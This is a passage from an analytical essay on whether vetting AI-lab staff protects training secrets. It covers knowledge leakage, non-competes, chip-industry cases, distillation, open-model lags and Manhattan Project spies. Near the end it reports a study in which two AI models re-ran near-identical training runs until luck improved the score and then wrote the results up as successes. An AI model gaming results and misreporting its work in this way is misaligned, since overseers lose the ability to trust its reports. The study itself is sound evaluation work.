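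Knowing how a competitor's product works is also not enough to be able to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the original firms estimated the time and cost of imitating the other 14. On average, a legal imitator needed about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its cost. Both varied widely, and for about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that no patent disclosed.

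If a product took two years to develop, a rival that learned how it worked a year after the innovator, and then needed 70% of the development time to copy it, would be about 29 months behind. Copying would take nearly 17 of those months. This estimate is rough because the one-year and 70% figures come from different samples, but it helps the case for vetting. Someone who steals complete working plans can save the rival much of the copying time as well as the wait for a leak. An idea as simple as the Chinchilla rule takes hardly any time to copy, so theft would save little beyond the wait.

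### How competitors find out

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business. It asked them to describe what was typical of their industry, so that nobody had to reveal their own company's practices. The executives rated seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

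| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's staff | 3.64 | 3.64 |

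Theft isn't on the list, so the survey can't show whether disloyal insiders matter more than employees changing jobs. The top item also isn't quite the same as independent rediscovery, because it includes research meant to work out what a competitor has done, which a firm may begin only because it has heard there is something to find.

The scores also don't measure how valuable the know-how from each route was. Executives might rate a route highly because it often supplies small improvements, and a score of 4 doesn't mean four-fifths as much know-how as a score of 5. Executives in the same industry often disagreed, and the sample included only publicly traded firms, so it contained few start-ups.

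AI training methods are more like processes than products, because customers use the finished model but never see how the lab made it. Levin and colleagues grouped industries by how firms learned about rivals' processes. In one group of 43 industries, hiring scored highest at 5.1, and conversations (4.8) scored above independent research (4.6). In the largest group, of 68 industries, hiring scored only 3.7 and conversations 3.2. Frontier AI probably belongs with the 43 because its researchers change employers often, although the industries within each group differed a good deal.

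Respondents to the same survey estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. For a typical unpatented process, the median estimate was a year or less in 74 of 129 lines of business (57%). For a major unpatented process, it was a year or less in only 22 (17%), and most of the other medians were between one and three years. The secrets most worth stealing therefore tended to take longest to duplicate without theft. This is some support for concentrating vetting on the people who know a lab's few big secrets.

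The executives rated secrecy as only moderately effective. For protecting a new process, it scored 4.31, above patents at 3.52 but below being first at 5.11.

A larger survey in 1994 collected 1,489 completed questionnaires from directors of American industrial research units. Cohen and Walsh (2000) used the results in *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*. They found that less research information passed between rivals in industries where secrecy worked well, but that firms spent a larger share of their revenue on research in industries where more information flowed. They measured this flow by the share of respondents who said that information from rivals had suggested new projects. An AI lab that closed every channel would protect its own ideas, but if its competitors did the same, it would have fewer of their ideas to build on.

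Which channel matters most depends partly on local law and custom. Cohen, Goto and colleagues (2002), in *R&D spillovers, patents and the incentives to innovate*, compared American and Japanese research labs and found that more know-how passed between rivals in Japan, apparently in large part because patents there spread more information. A ranking of channels from American manufacturers in the 1980s is therefore a weak guide to which channels matter most in AI.

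### Steel engineers who helped their rivals

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel found that loyal engineers sometimes give know-how to competitors on purpose. He interviewed managers at 11 American companies that made steel by melting scrap: the four largest in the industry, six picked at random from a list, and one added because others had told him it behaved differently. All except that last company traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free.

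A typical trade began when an engineer got stuck and phoned someone at another company, often someone he had met at a conference. That person would refuse if the answer was vital to their own firm. If it was useful but not vital, they would help and expect a similar favour later. Nobody kept count of these favours, but managers said they dealt mainly with firms that had something to offer in return.

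Von Hippel explained why an employer might approve of this with a simple game. Let R be what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm after a rival has it too, and let ΔR be the extra it earns while the rival doesn't. Two firms each start with one piece. There are three kinds of outcome:

- If both share, each has two pieces and earns 2R.
- If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR.
- If only one shares, it is left with R, while the other earns 2R + ΔR.

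Firms earn more by trading know-how than by keeping it to themselves when R is greater than ΔR. If R is $1 million and ΔR is $300,000, each firm earns $2 million by trading and $1.3 million by not trading. If ΔR is $3 million instead, each firm earns $4 million by not trading and still only $2 million by trading. A firm can always earn more from a single exchange by taking help and giving none, but it then risks getting no more help.

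Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely, but stopped when a big government contract was coming up and started again after someone had won it. They stopped because rivals had no time to solve the same problem independently in those few months, which made exclusive knowledge worth much more.

But engineers' judgement about what to share can cost their firm a lot of money. One steel company was the only small mill that could roll a certain shape, and it earned an extra $140 a ton, about half the cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod. It apparently lost that advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

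Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the same industry and a neighbouring one, specialty steel. In the previous year, 83% had given technical information to a colleague at another steel firm. Only 2% of those whom colleagues had asked for help had never given it. Managers mostly shared information in ways that fitted their employers' interests, and firms whose staff took part tended to perform better. Sharing may not have caused the better performance, because engineers at successful firms may know more that others want to ask about.

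Mansfield treated the fast spread of information between firms as leakage that cost innovators money. Von Hippel suggested that much of it might be trade, in which case a firm's net loss is smaller than the know-how it gives away, because it gets some back. Any estimate of what AI labs lose through conversation should subtract what their researchers learn in return.

Labs racing to release a better model are probably most like aerospace firms before a contract is awarded. Engineers at different labs might reasonably help each other fix an unstable training run, but a major new training method is very valuable to a lab if no other lab has it. An engineer may also share know-how for personal reasons, such as to impress a future employer.

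A foreign intelligence service could use this custom for elicitation by sending a real scientist with useful answers to trade. Steel managers told Schrader that people could refer others to the source of what they had learned but weren't supposed to pass it to a third company themselves, a rule a spy would ignore.

### What job moves carry

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, used patents to trace how know-how spread in the chip industry. A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, so citations leave a partial record of who learned from whom. Almeida and Kogut checked whether later patents citing important semiconductor patents came from the same region more often than one would expect. This was true in Silicon Valley but not in most other regions. They then tracked major patent holders as they changed employers,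 and found that these moves helped to spread know-how locally.

Patent citations are an imperfect record of how knowledge spreads. A patent examiner or lawyer may add a citation to a document the inventor never knew about. Patents also don't record an engineer's memory of which approaches failed, though this may be the most useful thing the engineer brings to a new employer. Patent studies therefore probably understate how much knowledge spreads when people change jobs. Unwritten skill was just as important in weapons design.

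Another difficulty is that firms poach engineers from companies whose technology they already follow, so some of the citations after a move might have happened anyway. To isolate the effect of the move, researchers need something that affects how freely engineers can change jobs but is unrelated to the technology.

Michigan created a natural experiment on non-compete agreements in 1985. The state had banned them since 1905, but its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban along with other statutes, apparently without noticing the effect. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-compete Experiment*, used patent records to see when inventors changed companies. They compared Michigan before and after the repeal with other states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to move, relative to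 inventors in those states, and the drop was larger among specialists in narrow technical fields.

That is a modest effect. In Case A of the model, job moves and talk make up 2 of the 7 units of risk. Even if all 2 units came from job moves and losses fell in proportion to moves, an 8% cut in moves would remove 0.16 units, about half of what vetting removes at e = 0.3. But many of the inventors had presumably never signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had was probably larger.

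Enforcing non-competes can also backfire. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional Disadvantage?*, found that the Michigan change drove inventors to states where employers couldn't enforce the agreements. A country that used non-competes to keep its AI researchers from joining foreign employers might lose some of them to those employers as a result.

More recent studies have similar findings. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that these workers then changed jobs about 11% more often. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in many states' laws and found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the next decade. Some of that drop could be because firms keep more inventions secret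 once their staff can't leave so easily, though the paper attributes it to less innovation.

### California's rule and the AI labs

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since January 2024 its law has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states. Some other states let an employer block a move because the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job, but California courts reject that argument. A lab in San Francisco can't stop a researcher from moving straight to a competitor, though it can sue over actual or threatened misuse of a trade secret. xAI won its temporary order against Li after alleging that he had copied files.

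Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. After a year on full pay without access to current work, most of what a researcher remembers about training methods would be out of date. Quantitative trading firms, which supporters of strict vetting offer as a model for AI labs, also rely on long non-competes. If those firms keep secrets well, it is partly because of these non-competes, which California labs can't use.

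The labs' main substitute is pay. Stock that vests over several years gives people a reason to stay, as it allegedly did for Alfozan. But a competitor can offer enough to replace the stock a researcher gives up by leaving.

### From TSMC to Samsung and SMIC

The chip engineer Liang Mong-song took his know-how across two borders. He spent about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making advanced chips, and resigned in February 2009 after it passed him over for a promotion. His contract barred him from joining a competitor for two years. He taught at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which has close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after the restriction ended. TSMC sued him later that year.

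In 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court ordered Liang not to disclose TSMC's secrets and not to work for Samsung until the end of 2015. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2015, when it had only a few months left to run. The case was civil, so he was not convicted of a crime, and the courts did not determine how much of Samsung's progress was due to him.

TSMC claimed much more, and submitted an expert comparison to argue that Samsung's chips had grown steadily more like its own. Samsung started mass production of its 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, ahead of TSMC's rival 16-nanometre process. But Samsung also had its own large research teams and a long-standing research alliance with IBM, so we can't tell how far behind it would have been without Liang.

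In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was then struggling with the older 28-nanometre generation. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in volume in late 2019. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, which he said would normally take ten or more. He had an obvious interest in making that claim, and he ultimately stayed at SMIC. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a 7-nanometre SMIC chip and described the process as a close copy of TSMC's.

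No court has found that Liang took TSMC's secrets to SMIC. He joined SMIC more than eight years after leaving TSMC, so he could hardly have remembered the details of a 7-nanometre process that TSMC developed after he left. He more likely brought experience of how to run such a project and which problems to expect. SMIC may have had other sources too. In 2009, long before Liang joined, a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay $200 million to settle.

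TSMC could not have predicted any of this from a background check when it hired Liang. Later monitoring might have revealed his resentment at losing the promotion, but he was free to resign. The non-compete delayed his move to Samsung's payroll by two years, although TSMC argued that he had helped Samsung during that time through his teaching.

### A neighbouring firm and a foreign state

Most of these studies concern competitors in the same country. The steel engineers had met at industry meetings, and Almeida and Kogut found that know-how often stayed within a region even when many firms wanted it. If AI know-how is as local, staff who change jobs in San Francisco will spread a method to the other American labs well before it reaches Beijing, which is what the model's two cases assume.

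Published work is much less local. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used citations to measure how long ideas took to pass between American firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patented technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's single year because they include the time the second firm needed to do and publish its own research, and AI moves faster than these industries did. But the gap between papers and patents suggests that a lab can slow its rivals somewhat by publishing less, whether or not it vets its staff.

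Liang's career is a reason to be careful with Case B of the model, which assumes that a foreign state learns nothing from job moves or talk. If these routes added half a unit to the risk, the expected lead over that state would fall from 8 months to 6.9. Removing every disloyal insider would then lengthen the lead by 40% instead of 50%, and vetting at e = 0.3 would lengthen it by about 9% instead of 11%.

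## How quickly rival AI developers catch up, and by what routes

A rival's lag is easier to measure in AI than in steel or chips, because anyone can give two released models the same test. The best figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones, so the lag of open-weight models also roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States.

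### Three months, or perhaps ten

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models released at different times on a single index. For each leading open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

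Most other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, but also a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

Open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on that test, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*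 gives six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on its tests.

A developer can also do well on a public test by training on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that the gap has been 6 to 18 months for as long as open models have existed. Three months is therefore probably near the bottom of the plausible range.

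All these estimates measure the lag from the day a company releases a closed model, which it may already have had for months. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. A thief who took the methods behind an unreleased model would gain that time in addition to the estimated lag.

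We also can't infer from a lag how the follower caught up, because it combines the effects of job moves, papers, hacking, theft and rediscovery with those of chips and data. Moonshot could match Anthropic's score with its own method and never learn Anthropic's, or it could know Anthropic's method for months before it has the chips to use it. The three-month lag happens to be close to the 3.4-month lead in Case A, but the lag is for whole models and the lead is for single insights.

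A developer's lag behind the frontier can be a misleading measure of what it knows. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind, nearly three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon is in the same country as OpenAI and Anthropic and recruits from the same pool of engineers. If local hiring and gossip mattered most, we would expect it to be closer to the frontier than Moonshot. But Amazon may have been aiming for something other than a top score, in which case the lag reflects its aims as much as its knowledge.

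### Chips or secret methods

The more of a lab's lead comes from computing power, the less there is for a spy to take. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the computing power that went into training it. They then fitted this equation:

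ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score and C is the computing power. The period term captures progress shared across the field. The developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company, which the paper calls its "secret sauce", and the model term captures whatever remains.

Better methods and more computing power both add to the right-hand side of the equation, so progress in methods can be expressed as an equivalent increase in computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.79. Shared progress over the period added 0.69, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A lab at the start of the period therefore needed about 7.5 times as much computing power as a lab at the end to get the same score.

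Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The computing power used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, far more than the gain from methods. Methods mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers got the same score with about a sixtieth of the computing power that others needed. Even within a single developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for release date and computing power.

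One reading is that AI developers have few algorithmic secrets worth stealing. A company whose own models differ 41-fold in efficiency doesn't seem to have a recipe that works every time, so a rival that wants to reach the frontier should buy chips instead. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power.

The other reading is that methods matter most to developers who can't get the chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. This sevenfold gap is about the same size as the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. In the equation, a Chinese developer with a seventh of the chips would catch up if its methods were seven times as efficient. The 41-fold spread could also support this reading, because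 if nobody can predict which training runs will turn out well, a record of what worked would spare a poorer rival many expensive failures.

The first reading seems better for American labs competing with each other, and the second for a foreign state short of chips. But the study doesn't show how much either could steal. It excludes reasoning models, including OpenAI's first, o1, which may have depended on the most valuable secret of the period. For the big closed models, it relies on outsiders' guesses about size and training data. It estimates OpenAI's advantage over small developers at about tenfold, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may be no advantage at all.

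The methods behind a company's advantage may not be secret, either. Microsoft had one of the largest advantages in the study, at about 60-fold. It trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, and described this in its papers.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies that spend so much less can stay within months of the frontier. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models.

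Labs with more chips probably have an advantage in inventing new methods, because most of a lab's computing budget goes on experiments and more chips let it test more ideas. DeepSeek has come up with some very good methods, but reasoning models and scaling laws came from companies with plenty of chips.

Copying can happen through gossip, hiring or working backwards from public information. Epoch AI doubts that it makes up for a tenfold gap, partly because know-how flows both ways and copying takes time. A rival that understood a new model's methods on release day might still need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If a spy had given them a leading lab's full experimental records, they could presumably have skipped many of those experiments. Their heavy experimentation is therefore weak evidence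 that they don't have such a spy, though a company might repeat stolen experiments to check the results.

Training on the output of another company's model has come to be called distillation. (In the original, stricter sense, the new model learns from the probabilities the old one gives to every possible next word, which outsiders usually can't see.) It works like this:

1. The follower opens accounts with the leading lab, or buys access through someone else.
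2. It sends the lab's model a very large number of questions and tasks.
3. It keeps the answers, along with any reasoning the model shows.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At roughly 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), that would be at least 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass much of the ability of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

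Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold. Distilled models may do worse on tasks outside the usual tests, and a developer probably still has to run its own large-scale trial-and-error training to build a model that reasons well. A leading lab can also withhold its best model or offer it only to selected customers.

Distillation needs no insider, so staff vetting does nothing to stop it, though checks on customers and limits on what they can download might help. Distillation also reduces what a lab gains by keeping its methods secret, because a rival that distils a model gets some of the benefit of the methods behind it without learning them. A lab could therefore keep an insight secret for two years and still lose most of its commercial advantage in six months.

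### Researchers on the move

Nobody publishes a full count of staff moves between AI labs, so most of what outsiders know comes from news about famous people. Axios reports that John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, left for Anthropic the same month Shazeer left for OpenAI. Soon afterwards, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly going back to OpenAI.

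The largest reported figure for staff moving from one company to another is the more than 400 former Apple employees who now work at OpenAI. Apple isn't a frontier lab, and many of them may know more about phones than about training models. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. If this is true, OpenAI elicited the information during recruitment, when people are trying hard to impress.

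Retention figures give a better idea of the overall flow. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic still had 80% of its employees two years after hiring them, against 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. OpenAI's figure implies that about 18% leave each year. At that rate, a lab with 2,000 researchers would lose about 360 a year. Many of them wouldn't go to a competitor, and each would take much less than a spy copying files, but they would outnumber the 20 compromised employees at the peak of Dean's forecast by 18 to 1.

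Some researchers have moved from American labs to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025, after about 17 years, to lead basic AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent later that year. There is no good count of such moves. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, and that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI or Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

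DeepSeek seems to have needed few staff who had returned from abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked at about 200 authors of its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, mostly for a single year. Job moves from American labs are therefore unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek knows, though one well-placed person could still have helped, as Liang did in chips.

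A background check when Google hired Wu could hardly have predicted a move 17 years later. Security clearances would keep some people who might leave for China away from the most sensitive work, but mainly by excluding foreign nationals, most of whom would have stayed.

### The retreat from publishing

DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. A year later, OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That is a large change in lead time, about twice the lag that Raschka found for the best open-weight model.

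Chinese developers have been more open than American ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model, which American labs could read. Some Chinese developers are now sharing less too. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed.

Even after a lab publishes a full paper on an insight, rivals can still gain by stealing the details it leaves out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who try to replicate a paper typically run into details it didn't specify, and have to experiment to work them out. The engineers who ran the original experiments know those details, and so does anyone who has copied their code.

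When a lab stops publishing, disloyal insiders account for a larger share of the remaining risk, but this raises the value of vetting only slightly. In Case A, papers and products together make up one of the seven units of risk. If half of that unit comes from papers, a lab that stops publishing altogether removes only that half, because it still has to sell its products. The gain from removing every disloyal insider then rises from 17% to 18%.

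### What insiders think the secrets are worth

People who work at AI labs, or talk to those who do, have a better idea of how much is still secret. Buck and Anders estimate how much this private information is worth in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck, who drafted the post, guesses that access to one company's private information would be about as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

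At the historical pace in the RAND study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, so 2.5 months of progress is worth about 24% more computing power. In 2024, supporters of strict vetting expected secret methods to be worth far more, the equivalent of ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Even a tenfold advantage would take more than two years of progress at that pace.

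The two figures measure slightly different things. Buck was asking what would help him make AI safer, and he thinks algorithms are the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose. A competitor would care much more about them. He also hears a lot of rumours, so he may already know more about the labs' work than a foreign intelligence service does. And he argues that labs have few secrets partly because the gap between open and closed models is small. Buck and Anders concede in a footnote that distillation makes this gap a poor guide, because the followers' methods may be further behind than their models.

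Buck's account suggests that a lot of information gets out through talk. He often hears the best gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers have occasionally told him what seemed to be important proprietary information. He has also heard that OpenAI, though secretive about reasoning training, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about it. A lab that can't tell which of its secrets are still secret will find it hard to decide whom to vet most closely.

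Other parts of the post strengthen the case for vetting. It estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't, so one disloyal engineer could give away a lot. It also expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to grow if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, because that company would have less reason to release its models and gossip might stop reaching outsiders. Two months would also bring much more progress than they do now.

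### Four insights and how they spread

The history of particular methods shows the routes by which rivals catch up better than any average does. Blank cells in the table mean there is no reliable public information.

| Insight | First use | First public hint | First known replication | Known route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | | March 2022, DeepMind's paper | Before the paper, at OpenAI and Anthropic | |
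| AlphaFold 2's design for predicting protein shapes | 2020, DeepMind | Late 2020, contest results and an outline | Mid-2021, in part, by academics | The public outline and their own research |
| GRPO, a cheaper form of training by trial and error | By February 2024, DeepSeek | February 2024, DeepSeek's paper | By September 2024, Alibaba | The paper |
| Reasoning training | By November 2023, OpenAI | November 2023, press reports about "Q*" | November 2024, DeepSeek's preview of R1 | Partly o1's release |

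Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, but they don't say how those people knew. The two companies may have run the same experiments or heard about DeepMind's. The rule fits in one sentence, so even people inside the companies may be unable to tell which happened.

The academics who copied AlphaFold 2 worked for seven months from a public outline of the system, without the details of its architecture or training. Their paper on the resulting system, RoseTTAFold, came out on the same day as DeepMind's. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, although the last ten points may have been the hardest to gain.

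Reasoning training is the most useful case for judging vetting because OpenAI tried to keep it secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, at least ten months after the work began. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model two months later and released R1 in January 2025. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release, which equals the time between the releases of the o1 preview and R1. Counted from November 2023, when the press first reported on OpenAI's project, the lag is 14 months.

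Some rivals may have been much faster. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning training within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, the others put serious effort into it.

If these dates are about right, the value of a theft would have depended heavily on when it happened. A disloyal employee who passed the method to DeepSeek in November 2023 might have saved it up to a year, though that estimate may be too high because we don't know how complete the method was then. In the week after the announcement, the same leak would have saved DeepSeek two months at most, and a lab as quick as Anthropic perhaps two weeks. This is a good argument for vetting and watching people especially closely if they work on unreleased methods, and for not spending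 much to protect a method after release, unless the secret is the code.

None of the four histories includes a known disloyal insider. This is only weak evidence that rivals catch up without one, because a company that had stolen a method would present it as its own research, and four well-known successes aren't a fair sample of what labs keep secret.

### Two proofs on one day, and a method nobody rediscovered

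Government and university cryptographers have sometimes made the same discovery independently, and AI labs now seem to do so too. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. Both companies included a version for the proof-checking program Lean.

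OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were similarly capable, evidently reached the same result at about the same time. They were probably not as close as the shared publication date suggests, because OpenAI may have already had a finished proof and decided to publish it when Anthropic did. But even if one lab was a few months ahead, a rival that stole its proof would have gained only those months.

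A famous open problem is quite different from a secret training method, though. Everyone in the field knew the question, most expected this answer, and a proof checker can confirm a correct solution almost at once. A lab that lacks a secret method may not know there is anything to look for. It has to come up with the idea, run costly experiments to test it, and work out whether a small improvement is real or luck.

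*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could rediscover a training method that way. The method was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and was asked to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

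Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, then wrote up the results as if they had succeeded.

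If this result is typical, some secret methods are safer from rediscovery than the fast copying of o1 suggests. But it comes from testing only one method with two models, each on a small budget by the standards of a large lab. A rival has hundreds of researchers as well as AI models, and those researchers go to the same conferences and read the same papers as the people they are trying to catch up with. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

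If AI learns to rediscover methods with few resources, vetting will help less. In Case A, doubling the rate of rediscovery would cut the expected lead from 3.4 months to 2.7, and removing every disloyal insider would lengthen the lead by 12.5% instead of 17%.

Newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO also struggled to reproduce it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, but didn't match the original paper's result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several experiments failed. Knowledge of the idea wasn't enough, so in a case like this an employee who leaks the working code does much more damage than one who explains the method to a friend.

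## What fully cleared weapons and cryptography programmes kept secret

AI labs have only recently begun to vet staff seriously, so nobody yet knows how much a full clearance regime would help them. Governments have run such regimes in nuclear weapons and codebreaking since the Second World War, investigating staff, dividing the work and controlling what scientists published. Enough has since become public to work out how long some of their secrets lasted.

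### Two spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme, designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Security officers there read mail and listened to phone calls but didn't catch a single spy (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). At least four worked there: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified in 2019. The technical staff numbered about 3,000, so there was one known spy for every 750 people, or 0.13%. Dean's forecast took a higher rate, 0.5%, from the Manhattan Project, though any undiscovered spies would narrow the gap.

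Fuchs had been an active Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. The German consulate in Bristol told the local police so the following year, but MI5, the British security service, gave little weight to an accusation from the Nazi government. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him for bomb research, and Fuchs contacted Soviet intelligence the same year. When Britain sent scientists to join the Manhattan Project, the Americans accepted its assurance that they were reliable, and Fuchs reached Los Alamos in 1944. An AI lab that shares secrets with a partner likewise depends on the partner's vetting.

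Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when recruiters picked him for Los Alamos, so he had very little past to investigate. In October 1944, around his 19th birthday, he went on leave to New York and offered his help to the Soviets. Wellerstein places his motives somewhere between ideology and ego. Like most later American spies, he turned to spying after he was hired.

Hall and Fuchs both told the Soviet Union about the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Hall was probably the first to pass on the principle. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, reports that Fuchs handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Neither man knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

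Fuchs also told the Soviet Union about an expensive failure at Los Alamos. The laboratory had planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for this design, so the chain reaction would start too early. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that this finding was completely new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test.

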